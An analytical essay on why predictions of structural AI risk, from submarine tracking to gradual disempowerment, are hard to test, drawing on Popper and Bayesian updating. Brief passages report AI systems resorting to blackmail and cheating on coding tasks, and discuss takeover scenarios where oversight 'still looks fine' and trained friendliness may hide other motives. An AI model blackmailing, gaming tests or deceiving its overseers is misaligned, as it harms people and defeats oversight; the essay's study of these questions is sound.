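# Why structural AI risk predictions are hard to confirm or refute

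## What structural risk predictions say and what testing one involves

Structural risk arises when a technology changes the incentives or the environment in which people act, even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as intended. As applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the term comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short Lawfare article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They wrote that analysts had done a good job on the harms people might do on purpose with AI and on the harms faulty systems might do by accident. The effect of AI on nuclear deterrence fits neither category, because AI might make nuclear war more likely even if nobody misused it and nothing malfunctioned.

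Predictions of structural risk cover subjects from nuclear strategy to the job market. They are hard to check because the chain from the technology to the harm is long. It runs through the decisions of people who may never use an AI system, and other causes affect those decisions at the same time. The difficulty depends a good deal on what is being predicted, and many predictions combine several claims.

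### Misuse, accident and structure

In the 2019 article, misuse risk covers people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when they fake video for political disruption or turn small drones into mobile bombs. Accident risk covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted these categories but objected that both tend to cover only the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policy then targets that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for offenders.

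The difference is clearest in what each approach imagines going otherwise. Someone thinking about misuse imagines a malicious user without the motive or the access, and someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient or more competent engineer. In both cases, changing one agent would make harm significantly less likely. The structural view assumes that in many situations it would not, because somebody else under the same pressures would do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the railway timetables of 1914 and compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a slope before the snow moves, but the equivalent measurement for a military rivalry or a labour market is much less obvious.

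AI and the structures around it can affect each other. AI may shift political, social or economic conditions so that even well-meaning and competent decision-makers feel pressure to make costly or risky choices. Existing structural pressures may also affect AI and produce harms that look at first like accidents or misuse, as the article argued of a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. Its military example is a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. In *AI Governance*, his chapter for a later Oxford handbook, Dafoe described the same pressure among developers, who can be pushed to cut corners on safety in a high-stakes race for advanced AI. He called this a structural risk and extended the idea to any trade-off between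 competitive advantage and something people value.

A test looks quite different depending on the direction. To show that AI has changed a market or a military balance, a researcher has to separate AI from everything else that changed over the same years. To show that competition makes AI less safe, the researcher has to compare developers under more and less competitive pressure, and AI is no longer the cause in question. The 2019 article gave five examples of AI's effect on structure:

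- Second-strike nuclear forces: AI could help a state track and perhaps destroy missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be secure, and the fear of this could push states to escalate first in a crisis.
- Cyber offence: AI may strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would add to the pressure on states to break into each other's networks pre-emptively.
- Monopolistic markets: AI may bring increasing returns to scale, which favour big companies.
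- Labour displacement: AI may make it more attractive for firms to substitute capital for workers.
- Privacy erosion: AI may make personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

All five predictions contain an "if", a "could" or a "many worry", and the article describes no result that would count against any of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen", and Dafoe asks readers of his chapter to treat its theoretical claims as hypotheses, so it seems fair to read their claims that way.

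Some of the five predictions are also less definite than they look. Dafoe thought it plausible that information technology weakens people's privacy from the authorities while strengthening their privacy from social peers. He also described how high fixed costs and very low costs per extra user concentrate an industry in a few firms but give everyone cheap or free services, so incomes may become less equal while consumption becomes more equal. The same facts could therefore make "AI erodes privacy" and "AI increases inequality" true or false, depending on whether the speaker means privacy from the authorities or from peers, and inequality of income or of consumption.

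### Mechanism, risk and outcome

A prediction of structural risk usually combines three claims that need different evidence. The mechanism claim is that AI changes some incentive or capability. The risk claim is that AI raises the probability of a harm. The outcome claim is that a harm has happened, or will happen, because of AI. The nuclear example shows the differences between them more clearly than the other examples do.

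Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Speakers in a March 2026 discussion on the site of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, treated this capability as central to deterrence. Missile submarines provide much of it because they are so hard to find. The mechanism claim is that AI makes them easier to find. Researchers can investigate this without waiting for a war, by studying sound in water, sensors and computing.

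Specialists who have studied this prediction disagree with it. Sanchez (2026), in the International Security article *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies in the debate, including quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to signals from passive sonar, which listens for the noise a submarine makes, improved detection. Sanchez judged the gain real but incremental, and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) noted that a navy can use the same tracking technologies to protect its own submarines, and expected protection to improve faster than the threat.

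On the other side, David Stupples, an engineering professor, has said the ocean is becoming transparent to machines, perhaps by the mid-2030s. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm another. Asia Times reported on Chinese articles that credit an AI-driven system with cutting the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 percent. It also reported a caution from Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute in London, that this would take many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the target vessels.

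Part of the disagreement may arise because "AI improves submarine tracking" can mean either that AI helps hear one submarine from further away or that it helps find a whole fleet before any of its submarines can fire. Good evidence for the first claim does little to support the second. According to Sanchez's abstract for an MIT seminar talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, finding a whole fleet would need a massive, coordinated search that experts widely believe to be far beyond any modern state.

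The risk claim adds a further step. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that knows where its opponent's weapons are can strike preventively with much less fear of retaliation, and that as such strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume its own forces are in greater danger. The risk then depends on how frightened governments respond, so either the mechanism claim or the risk claim could be true without the other.

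The prediction can hold even when the mechanism is weak. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation report based on workshops with nuclear and AI experts, Geist and Lohn wrote that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to combine data on enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security", a line quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, each superpower became convinced during the Cold War that the other might launch a disarming strike, and this conviction made accidental war much more likely. If such a belief is enough to raise the danger, Sanchez could be right about sonar and the danger could still rise because governments listened to Stupples instead, so acoustic evidence alone could not settle the matter.

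The risk claim can also fail when the mechanism is strong. Stupples thought that transparent oceans could increase stability by reducing the incentive for surprise attack, or create new instability as nations race to preserve secrecy. Both may be possible, but a forecaster who allows for both has not yet said whether risk will rise or fall.

The outcome claim would be that a nuclear war happened, or will happen, because of AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that the escalation might involve no AI system at all, and it would still be correct to say that AI had raised the risk. Investigators could search the whole record of such a war without finding an algorithm in it. Most years would pass without nuclear war whether or not AI had somewhat raised the risk, so AI could improve tracking and raise the chance of war for decades while no war took place.

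### Two standards of testing

Karl Popper gave the best-known account of what makes a claim testable. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled that in Vienna in 1919, followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmation of their theories everywhere. He once described a child's case to Adler that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler immediately explained it without having seen the child. Popper also imagined one man who drowns a child and another who dies trying to save one, and argued that Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain both men's behavior. If a theory would fit any outcome, the fact that it fits the actual one is not evidence for it. Popper concluded that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen."

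Popper's contrasting case was the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly shifted away from it, by an amount a physicist could calculate beforehand. Astronomers can photograph those stars only during an eclipse, so they did so then and compared the stars' positions with those in a photograph taken at night. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him on the need for both sides to lay down "criteria of refutation" beforehand. Otherwise the theory's admirers can reinterpret it after the event, which he thought had happened to Marxism.

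The encyclopedia also describes Popper's distinction between conditional predictions and prophecies. Natural science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". A prophecy is an unconditional "Y will take place". Popper thought long-range prophecies were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. Modern society is none of these, and it also depends on future knowledge, which nobody has yet. A prophecy that AI will cause a nuclear war by some date is the kind of statement he distrusted. A prediction in the form he preferred would be "If one navy can follow most of a rival's missile submarines, the rival will put its remaining forces on higher alert". It leaves open when, or whether, the condition will arise.

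Falsifying a theory is harder in practice than the eclipse suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who taught alongside Popper in London. Two astronomers had used Newton's mechanics to calculate where an unseen planet must lie, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune there. Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, physicists would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, rather than drop Newton. Large theories rely on auxiliary assumptions, which scientists can revise to protect the theory. Popper himself accepted that a single contrary observation is never enough in practice. Structural predictions rely on many such assumptions. If AI tracking improves and no crisis worsens, someone who believes the prediction can credit careful diplomacy, secret countermeasures or luck, and any of these might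 be the true explanation.

There is a further difficulty with applying Popper's standard to risk claims. "AI has raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to 1 percent" forbids neither a war nor a peaceful year. Read strictly, no single outcome could refute it, yet it's a perfectly meaningful claim and possibly a true one. For claims about probability, the more useful standard is the Bayesian one, which asks how much a piece of evidence should move a person's confidence. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, their notes for a statistics course at MIT, state the rule in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

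posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

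Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance to the claim that one navy can now use AI to follow a rival's missile submarines for days at a time. Her prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rival then abruptly changes where its submarines patrol. She thinks this is 60 percent likely if the claim is true and 20 percent likely if it is false, since navies also change their patrols for other reasons, including mere suspicion that they are being tracked. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so her posterior odds are 3 to 4 and her confidence rises to about 43 percent. A year then passes without nuclear war. If successful tracking would double the yearly chance of war from 0.5 to 1 percent, a peaceful year has a probability of 99 percent if the claim is true and 99.5 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.995, and her confidence falls from 42.9 to 42.7 percent. The peaceful year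 is evidence against the claim, but it is so weak that she would need a great many such years to change her mind.

Evidence can be consistent with a claim and still count against it. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with an example from David MacKay's textbook. Two people left blood at a crime scene, one with type O, which 60 percent of the local population has, and the other with type AB, which 1 percent has. A suspect called Oliver has type O. The likelihood ratio for his presence is 0.01/(2 × 0.6 × 0.01), or 0.83, so the blood is slight evidence that he was not there, because type O would probably have turned up anyway. Similarly, a layoff or a military scare that is "consistent with" a structural prediction supports it only to the extent that the event was less likely to happen without AI.

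The other caution is that likelihood ratios from separate findings can be multiplied together only when the findings are independent, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Five newspaper stories that all trace back to the same Chinese figure of 5 percent are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Popper's standard and the Bayesian one are more compatible than their histories suggest. If a prediction rules out a result, it gives that result a probability of zero, so the likelihood ratio is zero if the result occurs, and the prediction is refuted. If a prediction is vague enough to fit anything, it gives every result about the same probability as its rivals do, and the ratio stays near 1. This largely captures Popper's complaint about Adler in Bayesian terms. Popper differed in valuing improbable theories, since the more a theory rules out, the less likely it is to be true and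 the more ways there are to test it. A bold structural prediction may deserve low odds at the start, but evidence can change those odds a lot.

### What a testable prediction contains

For either standard to work, a prediction needs a measurable quantity, a size for the expected change, a date by which the change should appear, a comparison that stands in for the world without AI, and a failure condition, which is a result named in advance that would count against the prediction. The eclipse test had all five. The table compares it with an invented version of the submarine prediction, whose figures are only illustrative.

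| Condition | The 1919 eclipse | AI and submarine tracking (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Apparent position of stars near the sun | Range at which passive sonar detects a given submarine |
| Size | A shift calculated from the theory | At least double |
| Date | The day of the eclipse | End of 2035 |
| Comparison | The same stars photographed at night | The same recordings processed without AI |
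| Failure condition | No shift | A gain of less than a fifth |

Current claims meet some of these conditions. Stupples gives an approximate date, the mid-2030s, for the ocean becoming "transparent", but testing that claim requires a numerical threshold for transparency. A survivability of 5 percent is specific, but it means little without the figure for the same fleet facing the same navy without the new system. The horizon in the abstract of Sanchez's article is "the coming decades", which is a fair way to express a judgement but doesn't provide a year in which to check it.

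Comparison is usually the hardest of the five to supply. Sonar engineers can run the same recordings through two kinds of software, which is likely as close as anyone will get to observing the world without AI. Economists and historians can't rerun a labour market or a crisis in this way. Even the sonar test would settle only a claim about mechanism, not claims about later steps in the causal chain, and the navies that hold the recordings have strong reasons to keep them secret.

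In the table, a gain of less than a fifth refutes the prediction and a doubling bears it out. The wide range between them decides nothing, and the forecaster should say so before the results come in. Lakatos's point also applies here, because if a poor result could be blamed on bad recordings or an unusually quiet submarine, the two sides have to agree beforehand on which recordings and which submarine would count.

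## Early predictions that name no result that would count against them

Three early texts are a fair sample of how people first worded these predictions: the 2019 Lawfare article, Dafoe's handbook chapter, and part 1 of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Christiano about a slow loss of human control. None names a result that would count against it. Most of the other four conditions (a quantity, a size, a date and a comparison) are missing too, but some of these gaps are much easier to fill than others.

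### Hedges and conditionals

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that AI "might" make second-strike forces insecure. Only proof that AI could never do so would refute that claim. They also wrote that "many worry" AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders in cyber operations. This is a claim about opinion, so it stays true as long as enough people are worried.

Their firmest sentence about nuclear war, that AI would have "elevated the risk" if it frightened a state into escalating, is hard to test because it is compatible with both war and peace. The peaceful year in the submarine example hardly changed the analyst's confidence. If war had broken out instead, the likelihood ratio would have been 1/0.5 = 2, because she thought successful tracking would double the yearly chance of war. Her odds would have moved from 3 to 4 up to 3 to 2, raising her confidence only from 43 to 60 percent. She would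 have learned more from how the war began than from the fact that it did.

The three economic and social predictions, by contrast, are conditional. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the mechanism of each in parentheses after an "if". For example, markets may become monopolistic "if AI leads to increasing returns to scale", meaning that a firm that doubles its inputs more than doubles its output. This prediction would be wrong only if AI brought increasing returns and big firms gained nothing from them. If AI brings no such returns, the prediction stands whatever happens to markets.

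Popper approved of conditional predictions, but he had in mind conditions that a tester can arrange or recognise. Here the "if" clause is the mechanism claim itself, which is the thing in dispute, so the prediction forbids nothing until somebody checks it. The three clauses aren't equally hard to check:

- Monopoly: Dafoe noted in his chapter that inventing and training a model often takes orders of magnitude more computing than running one copy of it afterwards. That points towards increasing returns, although a company with many users runs a great many copies, and only its accounts would show whether its average costs keep falling as it grows.
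- Labour: the clause is that AI makes it "increasingly attractive" to replace workers with capital. A researcher could compare the price of doing a task with AI to the wage for the same task, year by year.
- Privacy: few people would dispute that AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell, so nearly all the uncertainty lies in what would count as eroded privacy.

Dafoe's chapter uses the same kind of wording on a larger scale. He grouped the extreme risks into four clusters: inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; war between great powers; the control and alignment of AI; and the erosion of values through competition. He wrote that a falling labour share of income "could" weaken workers' position, and that advanced AI "could" make crises escalate faster than humans can manage, known as a flash war. He candidly wrote that it was too early to say whether AI will strengthen, weaken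 or transform the state, so the chapter makes no prediction on that question.

Dafoe's chapter cites forecasts for the technology but gives no comparable figures for any of the harms. In the survey he cited, the median machine learning researcher gave an 8 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within one decade and 22 percent within two, and thought it more likely than not by 2060. He also wrote that general purpose technologies, which feed into many kinds of production and make further inventions possible, may look harmless and of little use in their earliest versions. That is a reasonable reading of the history of the printing press and the railway, but it also means that a first decade with little visible effect would be only weak evidence against his view.

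Some of his claims are easier to test. He thought that AI would probably bring political and economic change more quickly than most earlier general purpose technologies had. A historian who settled on a measure of change could check this, because it gives a direction and a comparison. He also said he wanted a framework concrete enough to yield "rich predictions", so it seems fair to hold the chapter to this standard.

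### A failure that looks like success

Christiano hedged much less. Most of part 1 is in the plain future tense. He argues that some goals are easy to measure over short periods and others are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but somebody who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice has no quick measure of success to learn from. Machine learning is an extremely powerful form of trial and error, so it will widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, and institutions that already favour what they can measure will favour it more. People will set up proxies for what they care about, such as reported crimes for crime, or wealth on paper for control over resources, and over time the proxies will stop tracking the things they stand for. Eventually the pursuit of measurable goals, rather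 than human intentions, will steer society.

Christiano's essay gives no dates more specific than "over time" and "eventually." A more serious problem is that the failure it describes would look like success while it was happening. A fall in reported crime would fit both his story and the ordinary hope that policing has improved. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano imagined people checking AI systems by watching videos of what they do, and wrote that the videos would "still look fine" after things had gone wrong. Encouraging indicators are therefore about equally likely whether or not his story is true, so they provide little evidence either way.

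The essay can still be tested, because some proxies have an independent check. Crime victim surveys, for example, record crimes whether or not households reported them to the police. If Christiano's mechanism is real, the gap between police figures and victim surveys should widen where police use machine learning to meet their targets, and widen less elsewhere. A gap that stayed the same for years would be evidence against that step of the argument, but weaker evidence against the claim that society as a whole loses control of its direction.

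Two of Christiano's later clarifications also make the essay harder to test. He meant it to describe what happens if people fail at "intent alignment", which is building AI that tries to do what its operators want, and his median expectation was that they would do this well enough to avoid catastrophe. A good future would therefore not count against the essay. He also conceded that part 1 was misleading about time, since the drift he described might come only shortly before much more dramatic events, with something like a year between things going wrong and an outright takeover. His phrase "slow-rolling catastrophe" had led readers to expect a much longer period in which to watch for the drift.

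Readers also disagreed about how the story ends. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the same discussion that the wording misled people, citing a Vox article whose author had taken part 1 to be about human irrelevance, with no armies of robots. Christiano accepted that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. Below Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), a commenter thought that most easily measured goals, pursued hard enough, would end in a universe "tiled with molecular smiley faces". If careful readers can't agree whether a prediction ends in irrelevance or extinction, they can't agree on what would refute it. An essay can also explain in detail how a failure would unfold and still give readers little idea of how probable it is. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* makes three objections to the view that part 1 is likely enough to worry about.

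The table lists what each prediction specifies and omits. "Direction" means the prediction specifies which way something will move but not how far.

| Text | Prediction | Specified | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Second-strike forces become insecure | Direction | Measurable quantity, size, date, comparison, failure condition |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Cyber offence gains on defence | Direction | Measurable quantity, size, date, comparison, failure condition |
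| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Markets become monopolistic | Quantity (returns to scale), direction | Size, date, comparison, failure condition |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Capital displaces labour | Direction | Measurable quantity, size, date, comparison, failure condition |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Privacy erodes | Direction | Measurable quantity, size, date, comparison, failure condition |
| Dafoe | Labour's share of value falls | Quantity, direction | Size, date, comparison, failure condition |
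| Dafoe | Change comes faster than with earlier technologies | Direction, comparison | Measurable quantity, size, date, failure condition |
| Dafoe | Crises escalate too fast for humans | Quantity (speed), rough size | Date, comparison, failure condition |
| Christiano | Measurable goals displace intended ones | Direction | Measurable quantity, size, date, comparison, failure condition |

Economists already measure returns to scale and the labour share, so those rows would be the easiest to complete. For the other rows, someone would first have to choose a measure, and that choice may determine the result.

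### Perspective and prediction

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their short 2019 article to persuade policy analysts that they were overlooking a kind of cause, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed set of forecasts. They called the impact of technological change "very hard to predict" and asked social scientists and historians to join the work. They also asked for more effort on international norms while things were relatively calm. The article set an agenda, so it had to say where to look, and the people who take it up should turn its suggestions into tests.

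A later post written with Jess Whittlestone, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, extends this defence by treating structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, one can ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. According to the post, one could still define a category of mainly structural risks, but its boundaries would be vague.

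A perspective is useful if it reveals causes or remedies that other approaches miss, but it can't be false. After the Uber crash, for example, early commentators blamed the test car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors'. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might cut their unit. The structural question led to a better explanation than the technical one. Investigators could establish that explanation because the pressures and the decision were inside a single company that kept records.

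The defence doesn't cover the claims that the same texts make about what AI will do. The *Clarifications* post gives as an example of a risk that AI "increases returns to scale in production", leading to more monopolistic markets. It drops the "if" that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had put in front of this claim. The post is still listing possible risks, so perhaps nobody intended a firmer claim, but a reader who sees only the later wording would reasonably take it as one. Anyone who says "AI is making markets more monopolistic" is no longer just offering a perspective and needs to give some evidence. One of the people who wrote the post later doubted the perspective's usefulness too, writing in the comments that the categories mostly introduced unnecessary abstraction.

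### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed structural prediction of recent years is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its own institutions without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system plotting to take power.

They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. They write that the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in most roles, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to do what its citizens want. Losses of human influence in one system then spread to the others, as companies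 that have replaced their workers use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion. In the end people might be unable to command resources or affect outcomes at all.

The prediction by Kulveit and colleagues comes closer to meeting the five conditions than the early texts did. It uses quantities with known baselines. Labour has received around 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. They also offer a comparison of a sort, contrasting AI with earlier technologies that made workers more efficient or automated narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic. Finally, they describe an end point, with the labour share falling gradually towards zero.

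Kulveit and colleagues, however, give no date for the decline in the labour share and name no result that would count against their thesis. A labour share of 60 percent in 2030 would barely affect the view of someone who expects the decline only once machines can do almost all cognitive work, because they would have predicted the same thing. The thesis would be in trouble if AI did most cognitive work for a decade and labour still took its usual share, but Kulveit and colleagues don't commit themselves to that test. Their claim about purchasing power also has an exception. They write that household consumption will weaken as the labour share falls "without unprecedented changes in redistribution", so generous transfers could keep household spending up without refuting the claim.

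Kulveit and colleagues also describe two versions of the outcome. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, and growth may hide the change. Poverty statistics could reveal absolute disempowerment, but detecting the relative kind requires measures of influence itself. Good economic news is therefore weak evidence against relative disempowerment, for the same reason that falling crime reports were weak evidence against Christiano's prediction. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is easier to test than his because the labour share is a published statistic that should fall, if they are right, even while growth looks healthy.

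The thesis also depends on conditions that might fail without proving it wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. If a political backlash stopped the progress, the prediction about what comes later would go untested. Someone could also accept the whole forecast and still deny that relative disempowerment is a catastrophe. Retired people already live on savings and pensions instead of wages, and few would call this a disaster. No statistic would settle that disagreement, because it is about how much influence people ought to have.

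### The charge from Mechanize

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the bluntest complaint about untestable AI predictions, but about a different kind of risk. It attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would have alien preferences and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and they open by acknowledging critics who say their work will destroy the world. Their interest in the answer is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

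They ask for predictions about earlier systems, since they say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory functionally unfalsifiable if it covers only future superintelligence and makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with this. Popper made a similar complaint about Adler, whose theory he said could be made to fit any case.

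Part of the essay is a dispute about which theory makes the observed behaviour of AI systems more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI systems resorting to blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and turning antisemitic, and said that a theory of alien drives predicts just this. Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviours are all thoroughly human, so a theory of human drives fits them better. They also wrote, in November 2025, that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, though this is what the theory of alien drives would most naturally predict. This fits poorly with the essay's title, because if everyday experience with chatbots counts against the theory, the theory is testable, and their objection is to how its defenders respond to the result. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered that friendly behaviour reveals little about a model's motives when developers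 have trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned because most possible motives for sharing food are not generous.

This criticism applies only partly to structural predictions. Most of them don't depend on a machine's hidden motives, and they concern navies, companies and workers that researchers can study now. A prediction of gradual change also implies intermediate stages, which are what Barnett and colleagues want to see. The criticism does apply to claims that the visible indicators will look fine until it is too late. Part 1 of Christiano's essay is vulnerable to it, and so is relative disempowerment for anyone who looks only at growth and living standards.

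The positive case made by the founders of Mechanize applies less well to structural predictions. They expect developers to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and correcting them. That works when someone can see the problem and has both the power and the incentive to fix it. Under structural predictions, no one has both that power and that incentive. A company might see that replacing its staff weakens the consumers it sells to, and go ahead because its rivals will. The essay's evidence that OpenAI's models became more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 has little bearing on that. The founders also have less to dispute in *Gradual Disempowerment* than in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, since successfully automating labour on a large scale would meet the condition on which Kulveit and colleagues' thesis depends.

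### Replies to the charge

Defenders of AI risk arguments often reply that if pessimistic forecasts are unfalsifiable, optimistic ones are too. Whether a theory can be tested depends on which rival it is compared with. Two forecasters may both expect AI to spread through the economy and take over more and more tasks, and disagree only about whether people will still have much influence at the end. Until then they predict the same observations, so nothing that happens can favour one forecast over the other. The optimistic claim that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, as earlier technologies did, also usually comes with no date or failure condition.

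I think this reply is correct, but it shows only that the two sides have equally weak evidence so far, not that they were equally likely to be right to begin with. Someone who forecasts an asteroid strike can say beforehand where in the sky to look, and people are right to be wary of prophets who can predict only the final disaster. How wary they should be depends on how unusual the forecast is and which side is making the more specific claim, and each side tends to think the other is. Either forecaster can also break the symmetry by naming an intermediate result that the other doesn't expect.

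When observations can't separate two forecasts, people can still assess the premises behind them. To lay the groundwork for this on a large scale, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several large language models to break down opinions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Guests who disagreed about extinction risk or jobs differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and rarely over current facts.

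For example, Sam Altman and Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate some jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains will concentrate and whether displacement will correct itself without government action, which are causal questions that evidence could help answer. They also disagreed about values, such as whether the change is worth the instability. Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs on extinction risk but only 37 percent of those on jobs. Many seemingly opposed views about jobs may therefore be compatible, so a study that confirmed one wouldn't refute the other.

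The method has limits, since guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts. Koçak and colleagues also did not judge whether any premise was true. They found that speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with fewer than a tenth of their factual ones, so the models often had to infer the premises that divide people.

Barnett and colleagues themselves assess premises in the second half of their essay. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy between training an AI and biological evolution, and Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only through the genome, while training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Readers can judge that reply without waiting for a superintelligence. The premises of *Gradual Disempowerment* can be assessed in the same way, some of them without a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues claim that companies that keep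 strict human oversight will lose out to companies that hand substantial control to AI. Trading firms, logistics companies and online retailers already differ in how much they delegate to algorithms, so researchers can look at which have been gaining ground.

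## How the meaning of structural risk has shifted

A forecast's failure condition works only if its words still mean the same thing when the result comes in. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers and lawmakers defined "structural risk", or the related term "systemic risk", in about half a dozen ways, and an event can count as a structural harm under some of these definitions but not others.

Definitions of structural risk differ in how they classify the fatal Uber crash of 2018, though its main facts are not in dispute. Engineers worried about rivals and about the future of their own unit had switched off the test car's emergency braking.

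### From a perspective to a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a perspective on "how AI technologies will both shape and be shaped by" their surroundings. They used the Uber crash to illustrate how surroundings shape AI. They wrote that more and better engineers might have helped, but that career and market pressures had also raised the risk, and that governments usually relieve such pressures through regulation and legal liability. On this view, the crash can be an accident and also have structural causes, because the structural perspective can be used alongside other labels. The perspective covers almost anything that competition affects, but it has no rule for deciding when structure matters enough for a harm to count as structural.

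*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) offers a partial rule for classifying risks. It separates AI risks that have structural causes from "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as nuclear war. In both groups, it identifies risks that "can play out without any malintent or incompetence", which therefore can't be misuse or accidents. This is the closest these early texts come to a category for harms with no culpable actor. The category includes insecure nuclear forces, eroded privacy and monopolistic markets. It excludes the Uber crash because the post attributes "some incompetence" to the engineers and says the crash could also be well described as an accident.

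So the case that Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose to show why a structural perspective is necessary falls outside the strictest structural category. Anyone counting structural harms must decide whether to include all harms with structural causes or only those in which nobody was at fault. The stricter count will probably always be small, because investigators who look long enough after a disaster tend to find somebody who made a mistake. Each such finding removes a case from the stricter count, even though the incentives are just as important.

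### Does "accident" hide negligence?

A commenter on the *Clarifications* post objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident. The commenter found it hard to imagine that the engineers hadn't realised the car would be less safe, and thought they had decided to put looking good ahead of safety. The reply conceded part of this, suggesting that the crash "can partly be described as an accident". Another comment set out a scale from the law:

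- Intent
- Oblique intent: the harm is a known side effect
- Recklessness: the person knows there is a chance of harm
- Negligence: the person should have known there was a chance
- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know

On that scale the crash is recklessness or negligence rather than an accident, and which of the two depends on what the engineers understood when they switched the braking off.

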